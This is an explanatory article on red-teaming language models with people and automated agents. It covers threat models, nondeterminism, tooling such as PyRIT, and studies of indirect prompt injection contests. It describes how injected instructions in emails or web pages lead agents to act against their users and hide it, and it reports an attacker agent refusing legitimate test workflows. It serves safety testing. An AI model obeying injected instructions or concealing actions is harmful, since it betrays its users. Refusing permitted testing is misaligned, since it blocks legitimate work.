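# Red-teaming foundation models with people and automated agents together: methods, reproducibility and cost

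## What red-teaming a foundation model involves

Red-teaming a foundation model means trying to make it produce harmful or forbidden behaviour, to find its weaknesses. Developers train foundation models on broad data and can then adapt them to a wide range of tasks; the term comes from *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021). The language models behind chatbots are the best-known kind. The same model may draft contracts and talk to a distressed teenager, and nobody can list beforehand everything that might go wrong in either task, so developers use people, and increasingly software, to search for failures.

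The target is the system being tested. It includes the model, its settings, any filters around it, and the system prompt, which contains standing instructions that the application's designer places before the user's input. The attacker is the person, script or AI agent that writes or sends the inputs. The judge is the person or model that decides whether a response counts as a failure. A jailbreak is an input or conversation that gets a model to comply with a request it should refuse.

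A model can fail without being jailbroken. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) reports that Microsoft's red team imitates both attackers and ordinary users who trigger harmful output by accident, and considers the accidental case probably worse. A team decides which kind of user to imitate as part of its threat model, which also states what counts as harm, which goals the attacker has, and what access and effort the rules allow.

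### One test from start to finish

In an invented, harmless example, a bookshop is about to launch a chat assistant that recommends detective novels and has instructions never to give away an ending. Before launch, the shop wants to know whether customers can get it to reveal the endings.

The team first defines the harm. A response fails if a reader could work out the culprit from it. The team then picks 40 novels from the catalogue, which gives the attacker 40 goals. The threat model also specifies that the attacker can use the same chat window as a customer, cannot see or change the system prompt, and gets five attempts per novel, each in a fresh conversation. Finally, the team records the exact target: the model's version, its settings, the system prompt, and a filter that scans outgoing replies for culprits' names.

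A member of staff then tries prompts by hand. The model refuses most of them, but a request framed as role-play works. This request becomes a seed attack, one that software then varies, translates or repeats. A language model adapts it to each title in five wordings, and a script sends the 200 inputs and stores the replies. A second language model acts as judge and marks each reply against the written rule. A person reads every reply marked as a failure, plus a random sample of the rest.

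One reply in that sample is about novel 17. It names nobody but mentions that the gardener's alibi was false. The judge model had passed the reply, but the person overrules that verdict because a reader could now work out the culprit. The person then logs the input, the full reply, the target's version and settings, the date, both verdicts and the reason for the change. Real logs record similar information. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) lists the usual elements as the prompt and response, the category of the finding, a risk level, and notes on how the tester chose that level.

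This is mixed red-teaming, because people and software each did part of the attacking and judging. The gardener's alibi also shows why the rule for failure is separate from the judge. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) write a threat model as a triple (*s*, *D*, *C*). The success criterion *s* assigns 1 or 0 to each pair of request and response, *D* is a distribution over the attacker's goals, and *C* is the set of conditions, such as access and resources. The judge *J* also assigns 1 or 0. The bookshop cares about *s* but can observe only *J*, which is a stand-in for *s* and often a poor one.

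### Why the same input can give different answers

Suppose the team sends the input for novel 17 again and gets a refusal. Nothing need have broken. A language model builds a reply one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. At each step it computes a score *z* for every candidate token, and the software turns the scores into probabilities and draws one token at random:

p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

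*T* is the temperature, which the operator sets. Low values concentrate the probability on the top candidates, and high values spread it out. Suppose there are only two possible openings, one leading into a refusal and the other into an answer, and the refusal's score is higher by 2. The answer then comes up about 12% of the time at *T* = 1 and about 2% at *T* = 0.5. Each token becomes part of the text from which the model computes the next, so an unlucky early draw can determine the whole reply. *Refusal-Gated Decoding* (2026) describes a defence against this. The software first checks whether the model's most probable continuation begins as a refusal. If it does, the user gets that refusal. Otherwise, the software samples a reply at random.

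Commercial services often give different replies to identical requests, even at temperature zero, where the software always takes the highest-scoring token. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* explains that servers process many users' requests together, in batches whose size varies with traffic, and the batch size affects the order in which the chip adds up numbers. The resulting rounding differences can change which of two nearly tied tokens scores higher. tianpan.co's *Temperature Zero Is Not Determinism* (2026) reports that, in that work, 1,000 identical requests to the model Qwen3-235B produced 80 different completions, which first split at around the 103rd token. Rewritten software that does the arithmetic the same way at every batch size made all 1,000 identical, but a tester who rents access to somebody else's model cannot install it. A split that late would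 probably not undo a refusal, since refusals tend to come in the opening words.

The verdict on a request can change from run to run. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, gave 876 harmful requests to four small open models, of 7 to 12 billion parameters, at four temperatures with five random seeds each. A seed is a number that fixes the sequence of random draws. A judge model labelled each response as a refusal, a partial answer or full compliance. Depending on the model, between 18% and 28% of the requests changed label at least once across the 20 runs. Temperature explained part of this variation. For Llama 3.1 8B, 5.1% of requests changed label between seeds at temperature 0, compared with 23.6% at temperature 1.

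Some of the instability comes from the judge. At least 9 of the 81 changes that Larsen counted for one model at temperature zero were due to judge noise alone, and swapping one judge model for another moved Llama's overall figure from 32% to 27%. Results changed constantly for requests for copyrighted text but hardly at all for requests about self-harm, which suggests that the instability arises where the line between allowed and forbidden is unclear. Larsen used plain requests without jailbreaks, and models far smaller than today's leading ones, so the percentages do not apply to other settings, though the mechanism does.

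An average success rate can hide changes in how likely individual prompts are to succeed. On 100 harmful prompts, Chouldechova and colleagues found that the share succeeding on a single attempt stayed mostly flat as temperature rose, except at the highest settings, while the success chances of individual prompts spread out a great deal.

Results can also differ for reasons other than chance. The same model may refuse a request in one product and answer it in another because the two products use different system prompts. A filter may block a reply that the model wrote, so a team testing the bare model and a team testing the finished product can correctly report opposite results. Providers also update their models. Cohere, a company that sells access to language models, tells developers that consecutive requests with a fixed seed will return the same tokens, but warns that internal updates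 may invalidate the seed. The bookshop's log entry about novel 17 therefore describes only the version of the assistant that was tested that day.

### How it differs from other tests

A benchmark is a fixed set of test items that many models answer under the same scoring rule, which makes the models easy to compare. Larsen's 876 requests came from two benchmarks. Bullwinkel and colleagues argue that a benchmark can only measure kinds of harm that somebody had already thought of. Red-teaming takes far more human effort, but it can find new kinds. Inputs that red-teamers discover often become benchmark items.

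A capability test measures what a model can do, whether or not its safeguards would normally allow it. The boundary between capability testing and red-teaming is blurred. *What is Red Teaming?*, a document from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, describes how Anthropic spent more than 150 hours with biosecurity experts to find out whether its model could help somebody cause biological harm. The company taught the experts to jailbreak the model and gave them an interface without the usual monitoring. Jailbreaking was only a means of getting answers, which the experts then assessed for accuracy and usefulness against threat models and diagnostic tasks they had helped define in advance.

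In a penetration test, security specialists try to break into a computer system, and they can usually reproduce the flaws they find. Bullwinkel and colleagues describe a video-processing application in which an outdated component let an attacker reach internal resources. The type of flaw and its cause were known, and the developers updated the component and isolated it from the network. A harmful reply from a language model rarely has such a clear explanation, and it may not recur when the tester repeats the prompt.

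These boundaries are not settled. Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024), in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, examined six industry exercises and the research literature and found no consensus on the scope, structure or success criteria of red-teaming. Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, object that red-teaming in AI has narrowed to finding flaws in models, whereas the older practice would have questioned the whole project, including whether to build the system at all. They have a point about the history, but asking whether to build a system doesn't produce results that can be counted, and most of the difficulties with rates, judges and repetition arise only in the narrower practice.

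### A short history

The term "red-teaming" comes from military war games. Prussian officers in the early nineteenth century used blue pieces for their own side and red for the enemy, and American planners kept these colours during the Cold War, with red for the Soviet Union. By the 1980s, according to Majumdar and colleagues, the US National Security Agency was using red teams to test the security of classified systems.

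Early red-teaming of language models was mostly manual. Researchers paid people to talk a chatbot into saying something offensive and collected the conversations. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022), from the AI company Anthropic, reported the largest exercise of this kind published at the time, in which 324 crowdworkers made 38,961 attacks. At every turn, the worker saw two replies from the model and chose the more harmful one. The researchers showed two replies partly because the models are random, so a second reply gave the worker another chance to catch a failure. About 50 workers produced roughly 80% of the attacks.

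A few months earlier, Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, had used a language model as the attacker. It wrote questions, the target (a chatbot with 280 billion parameters) answered them, and a classifier picked out the offensive answers. Of half a million questions, 3.7% (18,444) drew offensive replies, and no one had to write a test by hand. Perez and colleagues offered the method as a complement to manual testing, and warned that a biased attacker model would leave some topics undertested and a flawed classifier would miss some failures.

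OpenAI's *Advancing red teaming with people and AI* (November 2024) described the company's earliest efforts as primarily manual and sorted the methods then in use into manual, automated and mixed. In the mixed method that Ahmad and colleagues gave as an example, people write a first set of prompts and software generates many more from it. The bookshop followed the same method.

### Finding a failure and estimating how often it happens

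The bookshop can use its test in two ways. One is to find leaks and fix their causes. For this purpose, any leak is useful, however the team found it. It helps to drop approaches that fail, develop those that partly work, and send promising inputs many times. If a failure occurs in one reply out of 50, a single attempt has a 98% chance of missing it.

A team can also use red-teaming to estimate how often the model will leak an ending to customers. Refusals then matter as much as leaks, because the rate is the number of leaks divided by the total number of attempts. The team has to choose the inputs, the number of attempts and the settings before it sees any results, because an input that someone refined until it worked doesn't represent what customers type.

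It is easy to confuse finding a failure with measuring how often it happens. Bullwinkel and colleagues point out that one harmful response doesn't show how likely the same prompt, or a similar one, is to produce another. When they tested an image generator for gender bias, they sent each prompt 50 times and labelled the people in the pictures by hand, because one picture of a male boss wouldn't show whether the model tended to depict bosses as men. Summaries can also confuse the number of attempts with the number of failures. The Frontier Model Forum's summary of the experiment by Perez and colleagues states that about 500,000 questions elicited offensive responses, but that was the number of questions asked.

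A red-teaming method can have a high success rate and still find few distinct failures. When Perez and colleagues trained their attacker model to provoke offensive replies, its success rate rose from 3.7% to over 40% in the most aggressive version, but 78% of that version's questions contained the word "invisible". If a finding means a distinct, confirmed failure, thousands of those replies might amount to a handful of findings, because the model kept repeating one trick.

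Finding failures and measuring how often they occur can each supply material for the other. In Microsoft's tests of its Bing chatbot, more than 50 specialists took part in weekly exploratory rounds, and the failures they found became seeds for larger datasets that other teams used to measure failure rates. Rates measured this way apply to inputs like those the specialists found, and may differ from the rates users encounter. Chouldechova and colleagues observe that red-teaming used to yield mainly qualitative information about weaknesses but now increasingly yields percentages, which developers and researchers use to rank systems and attacks. They argue that many of these rankings compare numbers that measure different things.

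## Which tasks people do and which software does

Most red-teaming exercises involve seven tasks: choosing the harms, writing the instructions, writing seed attacks, varying or translating them, conversing with the target, judging the replies, and sorting the findings. In the bookshop's test, staff chose the harms and wrote the instructions and the seed attack, software varied and sent the attack, and a model and a person shared the judging. Other exercises divide the work in other ways, and automation changes each task differently.

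### The seven tasks

Choosing which harms to test for means deciding which failures matter. Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft start from the damage a product could do where people will use it, then work backwards to possible attacks. Software can quickly pick harms from an existing list, but the list, like a benchmark, omits harms that nobody has thought of. In *Who Does What in AI Auditing?*, Park, Barreto and colleagues (2026) built a tool for testing a shopping assistant around eight types of failure, such as invented product specifications and ignored budgets, and a person would have to add any other type.

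People and automated agents get different kinds of red-teaming instructions, according to a review of 38 manual and 190 automated exercises in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (Feffer, Qian and colleagues, 2026). People usually get an objective, sometimes with suggested strategies, and often a list of things they must not do. Agents usually get a role to play and a required output format, often with a statement that no ethical limits apply. Software can also write the instructions. In the same study, a language model rewrote five real sets of instructions into 45 versions, and their wording affected how often attacks succeeded.

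Software can write seed attacks for people who lack ideas, but those people may start to imitate the examples. Park and colleagues had 71 students, most of them new to red-teaming, attack a shopping assistant for 12 minutes with AI help and 12 minutes without. A model suggested attacks, which the students could send, edit or ignore. Thirty-three students used only suggested attacks, and 21 used none. Afterwards, 24 students said the suggestions had led them to attacks they might not have imagined, while six said they were drawn into the style or direction of the examples.

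Varying and translating seed prompts is the easiest task to hand over to software. Some conversions follow a fixed rule, such as encoding the text in another alphabet, and give the same output every time. Others use a language model to rephrase or translate, so the output can differ between runs and the request may change slightly. For this reason, PyRIT, Microsoft's open-source red-teaming toolkit, stores each input before and after conversion (Lopez Munoz, Minnich and colleagues, *PyRIT*, 2024).

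Holding the conversation means choosing each message in light of the last reply. A simple script sends its next message regardless of the reply. An attacker model can adapt, and can run hundreds of conversations at once, but it pursues the objective it was given. A person who notices something odd can drop the original goal and investigate it. Park and colleagues deliberately left the conversation to people, who read each reply and decided whether to press on, change direction or stop.

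A judge model can apply one rule to every reply, but it makes mistakes. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that judge models work well for simple tasks such as spotting hate speech, but are less reliable in medicine, cybersecurity and weapons-related science, where the team relied on specialists. Judge models can also get easy cases wrong. In a PyRIT demonstration, a chatbot protecting a nine-letter password revealed its eight distinct letters but omitted the second occurrence of the repeated letter, and the judge model marked the reply as a success.

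Sorting findings means merging duplicates, ranking the findings by severity and deciding which need action. Software can group thousands of records by their labels, though two records with the same label may have different causes. In Park and colleagues' system, software groups the reports by attack strategy, type of failure and product, and specialists decide which groups matter.

### What counts as mixed

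An exercise is mixed if people and software each do at least some of the attacking or judging. Attacking covers writing seeds, varying them and holding the conversation. Judging includes any later check of a verdict. For example, an exercise is mixed if people write every attack and a classifier judges every reply.

Choosing harms and writing instructions don't count towards the definition of a mixed exercise. People do both in practically every exercise, so a definition that included them would exclude almost nothing. The experiment in which Perez and colleagues had one model write questions and a classifier judge the answers was therefore automated, even though people designed it. Feffer and colleagues object that automation doesn't remove people from the process, because a person still frames the task. That influence is real and is a good reason to publish the instructions, but it doesn't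 make the run mixed.

A run is harder to classify when its instruction already contains an attack. In the PyRIT demonstration, the language model GPT-4o extracted passwords at levels 1 to 4 of Gandalf, a chatbot game from the security company Lakera that gets harder at each level. One version of the human-written objective told GPT-4o to get the password without asking for it directly. GPT-4o had to devise the attack, so that run was automated. A longer version prescribed a fictional setting, an emotional appeal and a way of disguising the password in the reply. That run was mixed, because a person supplied the idea and GPT-4o put it into words.

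Human review can also be so light that calling an exercise mixed means little. In Park and colleagues' study, after a student finished a conversation, a detector model proposed a verdict and another model drafted the report. The detector flagged a failure in 275 of 310 attempts, and the students chose the same category as the detector in 264 of those (96%). They submitted 150 of 160 drafted reports unchanged. This agreement is weak evidence that the detector was usually right, because the study counted only 51 of the 310 attempts as successful attacks and some students complained that the detector flagged harmless replies. The exercise was mixed by definition, since a person made each final decision. To show how much the human check contributed, a team would have to report how often reviewers overturned a verdict, and preferably how often they were right to do so.

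### Four common arrangements

The main ways of dividing the work differ in how much of the attacking people hand over to software. People can write a whole conversation and have software replay it, or write only the seed prompts and have software generate variations. They can also have an agent write all the attacks while they watch the results and redirect it, or leave the attacking entirely to software and check afterwards how it scored the results.

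| Task | Human script replayed by software | Human seeds varied by software | Agent steered by a person | Automated attacks reviewed by people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing harms | Person | Person | Person | Person |
| Writing instructions | Person | Person | Person | Person |
| Writing seed attacks | Person | Person | Software | Software |
| Varying or translating | Either, if needed | Software | Software | Software |
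| Holding the conversation | Software | Software | Software, with a person redirecting | Software |
| Judging | Either | Either | Either | Software, then person |
| Sorting findings | Either | Either | Either | Person, often with software |

These divisions are typical, and one exercise can combine several. People usually write the seed attacks and software generates variations, but in Park and colleagues' tool, software proposed the attack and a person edited and sent it.

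### The Kean University study

In *Preliminary Results of LLM Vulnerability Testing in Less Common Languages*, Kumar, Mardi and colleagues (2026) at Kean University took a human-written, 20-step jailbreak script about a bank heist, previously published in English, and ran it in French, Japanese, Hebrew, Arabic and Haitian Creole. The abstract describes the method as mixed manual and semi-automated, meaning that software carries out some steps while a person starts, steers or checks them. A responder agent tried to complete as many requests as possible, while a sentinel agent running in tandem watched for jailbreaks and filtered out forbidden content. The group recorded response times and an experimental score, the Adversarial Response Scoring System. It found high variation between languages and models, and concluded that no model was really jailbreak-proof.

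A fixed script lets a team compare a model's replies across languages step by step. If a model refuses step 12 in French but answers it in Haitian Creole, the team can investigate that specific difference. One confirmed harmful reply is enough to show that the model can fail in that language. Showing that its safeguards are weaker in one language than another takes more evidence, because chance and translation quality can both produce a difference. Twenty steps in five languages make 100 inputs per model, but only five conversations, and the steps within a conversation aren't independent. If the model refuses early, the rest of the script may not make sense.

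A person would rephrase a prompt after a refusal. In *Navigating AI Security*, a related student project, Mardi and Kumar used a dozen or more prompts and modified them in response to the models' output. Changing prompts this way makes failures easier to find, but the attack may then differ between languages.

Using two agents can help locate a failure if the log records their outputs separately. A user who sees no harmful answer can't tell whether the responder refused or the sentinel blocked a harmful reply. If more harmful replies get through in Haitian Creole, the responder may be complying more often or the sentinel may be worse at recognising harm in that language, and the two problems need different remedies.

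Response time is a poor measure of harm, because a long, harmless answer takes longer than a short refusal and server traffic affects both. The experimental score is more relevant. Mardi and Kumar describe it as ranking responses by appropriateness, compliance with ethical norms and resistance to misuse. A response can do well on one of these and badly on another, since a rude reply may give an attacker no help. The group also plotted all prompts and responses in a shared vector space, where texts with similar meanings usually lie close together. Such a plot can show that refused requests cluster, which may suggest a cause but doesn't establish one.

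The abstract doesn't name the models or give success rates, the number of runs, or the method of translation. It also doesn't explain who or what assigned the scores, whether anyone checked them against human verdicts, or how the two agents, which used OpenAI's programming interface, relate to the "leading foundation models" under test. Readers can't tell from the abstract alone how large the "high variation" was or whether it exceeded what chance would produce. *Adversarial Testing of LLMs Across Multiple Languages* (Kumar, Paredes and colleagues, 2024), an earlier paper from the group, reports significant weaknesses in Spanish, Russian and Traditional Chinese, but its abstract doesn't give rates either. The newer study comes from a July 2025 conference, so even the full figures would describe models that are now well over a year old.

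### Microsoft's red team and PyRIT

Microsoft set up its AI red team in 2018. By October 2024 the team had carried out more than 80 operations covering over 100 products, according to Bullwinkel and colleagues. That volume made fully manual testing impractical, so the team developed PyRIT and moved to manual work supported by automation.

PyRIT's six kinds of component match the seven tasks fairly closely. Datasets hold seed attacks and templates, and converters vary or translate them. Target components connect to the model under test, or to another model that helps with attacking or judging. Scorers judge the replies, memory records everything, and orchestrators combine the other components into a complete attack. A tester can use one component and do the rest by hand.

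The tests of Microsoft's small Phi-3 models show how the team divided the work. Over six weeks, people prepared datasets of hundreds of prompts and prompt-image pairs and tested a series of candidate models. The text tests covered 15 categories of harm and imitated attackers with low or intermediate skill. PyRIT converted the single-message prompts, sent them in bulk and scored the replies. It also ran the low-skilled attacker's conversations of five or eight turns, and a judge model checked every turn. People conducted the intermediate attacker's conversations themselves. Developers retrained the models between rounds, and harmful output fell in every category. Lopez Munoz and colleagues caution that the percentages of harmful output are inflated because the team wrote the prompts to draw out harmful replies.

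Bullwinkel and colleagues argue that automation shouldn't remove people from red-teaming. They leave it to people to set priorities, define new kinds of harm and design attacks on whole systems. In one operation, the team combined several hand-written inputs, some in a low-resource language, to extract private user data from an application. People also assess how chatbots respond to users in distress, and the team works with experts in psychology, sociology and medicine on guidelines for this. Human involvement matters most where the team lacks the relevant knowledge. When the team tested the Phi-3.5 models in Chinese, Spanish, Dutch and English, refusals learned from English-only safety training carried over surprisingly well to the other languages. The team left open whether this would hold for low-resource languages and how definitions of harm should change between cultures.

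In July 2026 Microsoft announced an External Red Team Alliance to bring in outside knowledge. *Enhancing AI security through global AI red teaming* describes gifts to 18 university labs on six continents, with no required deliverables. It also describes a separate network of specialists who can join red-teaming operations. *Professor Emily Tseng's lab receives support through Microsoft's new AI safety initiative* (Pistorius, 2026) reports that one gift, to Tseng's lab at the University of Washington, was $25,000. Only the specialist network adds people directly to Microsoft's own tests, and the announcement doesn't give the network's size or any results.

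### OpenAI's external testers

OpenAI has used outside experts for red-teaming since it tested the image generator DALL-E 2 in 2022. According to Ahmad and colleagues, internal staff usually set the first priorities because they know the model and its earlier test results, and the outside experts then refine or broaden those priorities. The experts get open-ended instructions for exploratory work, and specific threat models and a fixed reporting format for more structured tests. The interface also affects the division of labour. Testers can automate their inputs if they have programmatic access, while the ordinary product lets them see what a user would see.

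OpenAI tested DALL-E 3 first with people and then with software. Human testers found gaps involving misinformation, sexual content and self-harm, and GPT-4 used their prompts as seeds to generate more. In DALL-E 3, a language model rewrites the user's request before the image generator receives it. A GPT-4 classifier checked whether that language model refused forbidden requests or rewrote them sufficiently. OpenAI could therefore rerun the automated test cheaply, but the test measured only the handling of written requests, not the resulting pictures.

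After testing, people also had to decide what counted as a failure. Staff checked whether each example broke an existing policy and, if no policy applied, decided whether to write one or change the model's intended behaviour. Testers of GPT-4o, for instance, found that the model sometimes imitated the user's voice without being asked. OpenAI then built safeguards and an automated test for departures from the approved voices.

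### Dreadnode's agent

With PyRIT, a person still has to choose the components and write code to connect them. *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* (Dheekonda, Pearce and Landers, 2026) describes an agent from the security company Dreadnode that does much of this work. The operator states a goal in ordinary language. The agent selects from more than 45 attack methods, 450 ways of transforming a prompt and 130 scorers, writes a script, runs it and summarises the results. The operator can then ask it to try another method or concentrate on partial failures. People can also reclassify any verdict, and the totals update automatically.

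In the company's demonstration, the agent tested Meta's Llama Scout, an open model from 2025, on 68 goals. It ran 674 attacks (7,727 trials) in about three hours, and the operator wrote no code. One model, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, served as attacker and judge, so any blind spot in it could affect both the attacks and the verdicts. The case study doesn't report how many verdicts a person changed.

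The paper reports a success rate of about 85%, but its breakdown of 674 attacks lists 401 full jailbreaks (59.5%), 20 partial ones and 253 refusals. It doesn't explain the gap. The 85% appears to include 152 attacks that the breakdown classes as refusals. The paper counts 573 "findings", which is 85% of 674 and 152 more than the full and partial jailbreaks combined, and exactly 152 findings have low severity. Each finding is also a record of a single attack, with no check that it represents a distinct failure.

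The paper includes no controlled comparison with expert operators. In an interview for Help Net Security's *AI red teaming agents change how LLMs get tested*, Dheekonda said skilled people still do better at long chains of reasoning, social engineering that depends heavily on context, and new kinds of attack with little precedent.

The agent also sometimes refuses to build a legitimate test because its underlying model treats the operator's request as harmful. According to the interview, models with strong safety training decline to produce attack workflows for sensitive subjects such as self-harm and chemical or biological weapons. Dreadnode chose the Moonshot model for its demonstration for this reason. Switching to a more permissive model may allow the test to run, but it also changes the attacker and, in Dreadnode's set-up, the judge. If the agent refuses and nobody replaces it, the target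 never receives the attack, so the log has to record the agent's refusals separately from the target's.

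## Whether people, software or both find more failures

The usual reason for combining people and software is that together they should find more failures than either would alone. In November 2024 OpenAI argued that people contribute variety, while software produces attacks in bulk but tends to repeat known tactics or invent new ones that don't work. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security* (2026) describes a similar division, in which software supplies precision and people supply strategy and oversight. Automated attackers have improved much since 2024, so the argument needs checking against newer evidence.

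### The argument for mixing

The argument has three premises:

1. People and software find different failures.
2. Each can use the other's results.
3. The gain from working together exceeds the cost of coordination.

If all three hold, a mixed exercise finds more than a purely human or purely automated one with the same budget.

When people and software share a budget, each gets less of it, so the failures they find must differ enough to make up for the split. Suppose the bookshop's staff could find 12 distinct leaks with the whole budget, and so could software. With half the budget, each finds 8, because they find the easy leaks first. If 2 leaks appear on both lists, the total is 14 and splitting the budget was worthwhile. If 5 appear on both, the total is 11, and the shop would have done better to spend the whole budget on either one.

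In symbols, let P(b) be the set of findings that people make with budget b, and S(b) the set that software makes. Splitting a budget B equally pays off if

|P(B/2) ∪ S(B/2)| > max(|P(B)|, |S(B)|)

This covers people and software that work without sharing results. If they do share them, they may find more failures than this union, since the software can use a person's discovery as a seed attack and a person can get an idea from an odd reply in the software's log. But giving the software people's findings, reading its logs and removing duplicates all take time, which comes out of B.

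### Solve rates on Crucible

Crucible is a free website where people attack language models set up as puzzles, usually to extract a secret string. Users can type into a chat window or send attempts by script. In *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming*, Mulla, Dawson and colleagues (2025) analysed 214,271 attempts by 1,674 users on 30 challenges, made between February 2024 and March 2025. They work for Dreadnode, which runs Crucible and built the agent described in the previous section. Most of the targets were models that are long out of date, such as GPT-3.5 Turbo and Mixtral.

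The main results count user-challenge pairs, each covering one user's attempts at one challenge. A pair is hybrid if the user had both manual and automated sessions on that challenge.

| How the user attacked the challenge | Pairs | Share solved |
|---|---|---|
| By hand only | about 6,280 | 47.6% |
| By hand and by script | 187 | 63.1% |
| By script only | 160 | 76.9% |

In the table, the hybrid group did better than the manual group and worse than the fully automated one. Users chose their own methods, however, so the table doesn't show that mixing is worse than full automation. Mulla and colleagues point out that people have little reason to write a script for a challenge they can solve by hand in a few minutes, but good reason to write one when they are stuck. The hybrid group therefore has fewer easy successes.

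An invented example shows how strong this effect can be. A hundred users start a challenge by hand. Fifty solve it quickly without a script, so they count as manual. The other 50 turn to scripts and count as hybrid, and 30 of them succeed. The hybrid solve rate is then 60% and the manual rate 100%, even though 80 of the 100 users solved the challenge by starting by hand and turning to scripts if that failed.

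The groups also differed in persistence. The median user made 18 attempts, 41.1% of users never solved anything, and one user made 37,698 attempts, more than a sixth of the total. A visitor who typed three messages and left counts as a manual failure. The paper reports an average of 472.5 attempts per automated session and 8.0 per manual session. The automated average can't be right for the whole dataset, because the 868 automated sessions would then contain about 410,000 attempts, nearly twice as many as the site recorded. If the manual average is correct, the automated one is at most about 72. Users with scripts still tried far more often, so the solve rates partly measure persistence.

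The researchers inferred how users had worked from their sessions, without asking them. They labelled a session automated if it had more than 1,000 requests, or more than 40 in a minute, and manual if it had 10 or fewer. A trained classifier handled less obvious sessions and passed suspicious ones to two language models. One model flagged 580 sessions as automated and the other flagged 881. The researchers think the process probably labelled too many manual sessions as automated. These errors matter most for the hybrid group, because a single one can turn a manual pair into a hybrid pair.

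Automation had the higher solve rate on 25 of the 30 challenges, so its advantage can't come only from users scripting the easier ones. Many of these comparisons rest on very few people, though. On one challenge the rates were 75% and 8%, but only about four of its 87 users had automated anything. The data are reasonable evidence that persistent, scripted attacks solve puzzles of this kind, but not that adding a person makes automation worse.

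Crucible also has two overall success rates that look contradictory. Only 1.97% of attempts succeeded, yet users solved 48.79% of the challenges they tried. The first figure divides by attempts and the second by user-challenge pairs, which averaged about 32 attempts each. If every attempt had an independent 1.97% chance, 32 attempts would succeed at least once with probability

1 − (1 − 0.0197)^32 ≈ 0.47

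The close match is partly luck, since real attempts were neither independent nor evenly spread. But it shows how about half of attackers can succeed against a target that resists 98% of attempts.

The paper's claims about speed are much less reliable. It reports that successful manual attacks were about 5.2 times faster than automated ones, but its medians of 1.5 and 11.6 minutes differ by a factor of 7.7. Elsewhere it gives a median of 22 minutes for all successful users, which is longer than both medians. For one database challenge, the text gives a manual solving time of 167 minutes, but the results table lists no manual solves.

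### People against an automated search

A better comparison would set people and software the same tasks. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues came close to this in *The Attacker Moves Second* (October 2025). They attacked 12 published defences, most of which were originally reported to have near-zero attack success rates, and broke most of them more than 90% of the time. They tested some of the defences with both an automated search and a public contest that had over 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes.

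The tasks in the contest were indirect prompt injections, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email, web page or file that an AI agent will read, hoping the agent will obey them instead of its user. Contestants wrote the hidden text, watched the agent's actions, and tried again. In the automated search, one language model wrote candidate attacks, a second model scored the results from 1 to 10, and the software fed promising candidates back to the first model for revision. The search could query the target up to 800 times per scenario.

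The contest and the search had 29 scenarios in common. The contestants did better than the search as a group, but not always individually. At least one contestant succeeded in every scenario, while the search succeeded in 20 (69%). Only three contestants attempted all 29. The best of them succeeded in 75%, about two scenarios more than the search, and the other two did worse than the search.

Nasr and colleagues acknowledge that the effort was unequal. A scenario could attract hundreds of contestants, and only one of them had to succeed. The automated search ran only once per scenario, and the researchers expect that several independent runs would have done significantly better. Contestants also put more effort into some scenarios than others. The prize rules probably added to this by rewarding the shortest successful attack, which gave people a reason to keep shortening one that already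 worked.

By this measure, the search added nothing to the crowd's results, because the crowd had already broken all 29 scenarios. The search might have helped a single expert a lot. The best contestant failed in about seven scenarios and the search in nine, so together they would have broken every scenario except those in which both failed. The paper doesn't report how many scenarios that was. It notes that the search tried many techniques but, at a glance, none that was completely new.

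### The contest with over 250,000 attempts

In late 2025 the security company Gray Swan ran a larger contest, also on indirect prompt injection. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 participants made 271,588 attempts on 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times. In most scenarios, an attempt counted as a success only if the agent carried out the harmful action and its final reply gave the user no sign of it. The success rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

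The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) helped with the analysis. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* stresses that contestants successfully attacked every model at least once. It recommends contests because real attackers keep adapting to their targets, which a fixed set of test inputs can't do.

No automated attacker took part, so the contest can't show whether people or software find more failures. It also isn't evidence about typical people, since the 50 most active users accounted for about 88% of the activity. But it is good evidence that software can reuse attacks that people find. Researchers later used software to replay 2,679 of the successful attacks on the 13 contest models and two others. The 44 attacks that had worked on Claude Opus 4.5, the most resistant model, succeeded 44% to 81% of the time on each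 of the others. Attacks that had worked on Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, never succeeded on Opus.

A person's success against a strong model is therefore an especially useful seed attack. Software also helped find patterns that no contestant could have seen. The researchers compared the texts of successful attacks and found a group of 63, all from one participant, that differed only slightly but covered 21 of the 41 scenarios and nine models.

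### GPT-Red and the position in 2026

OpenAI's *GPT-Red*, published on 15 July 2026, describes a model trained to attack other models, mainly by prompt injection. OpenAI trained it together with a range of defending models. It rewarded the attacker when an attack worked, and a defender when it resisted an attack and finished its original task. As the defenders improved, the attacker had to find new methods.

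OpenAI then tested GPT-Red on an internal copy of the scenarios from Gray Swan's contest, with GPT-5.1 as the target. It reports that GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of scenarios and people in 13%. This is the most striking direct comparison available, but the human figure is probably misleading.

The contest's organisers kept 109 successful human attacks on GPT-5.1 for their benchmark, with at most nine from any one scenario. Contestants must therefore have broken GPT-5.1 in at least 13 of the 41 scenarios (32%). The technical paper, *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026), describes the comparison as one of average attack success rates. The 13% is probably the average success rate of individual human attacks, and the contestants' collective score would be higher.

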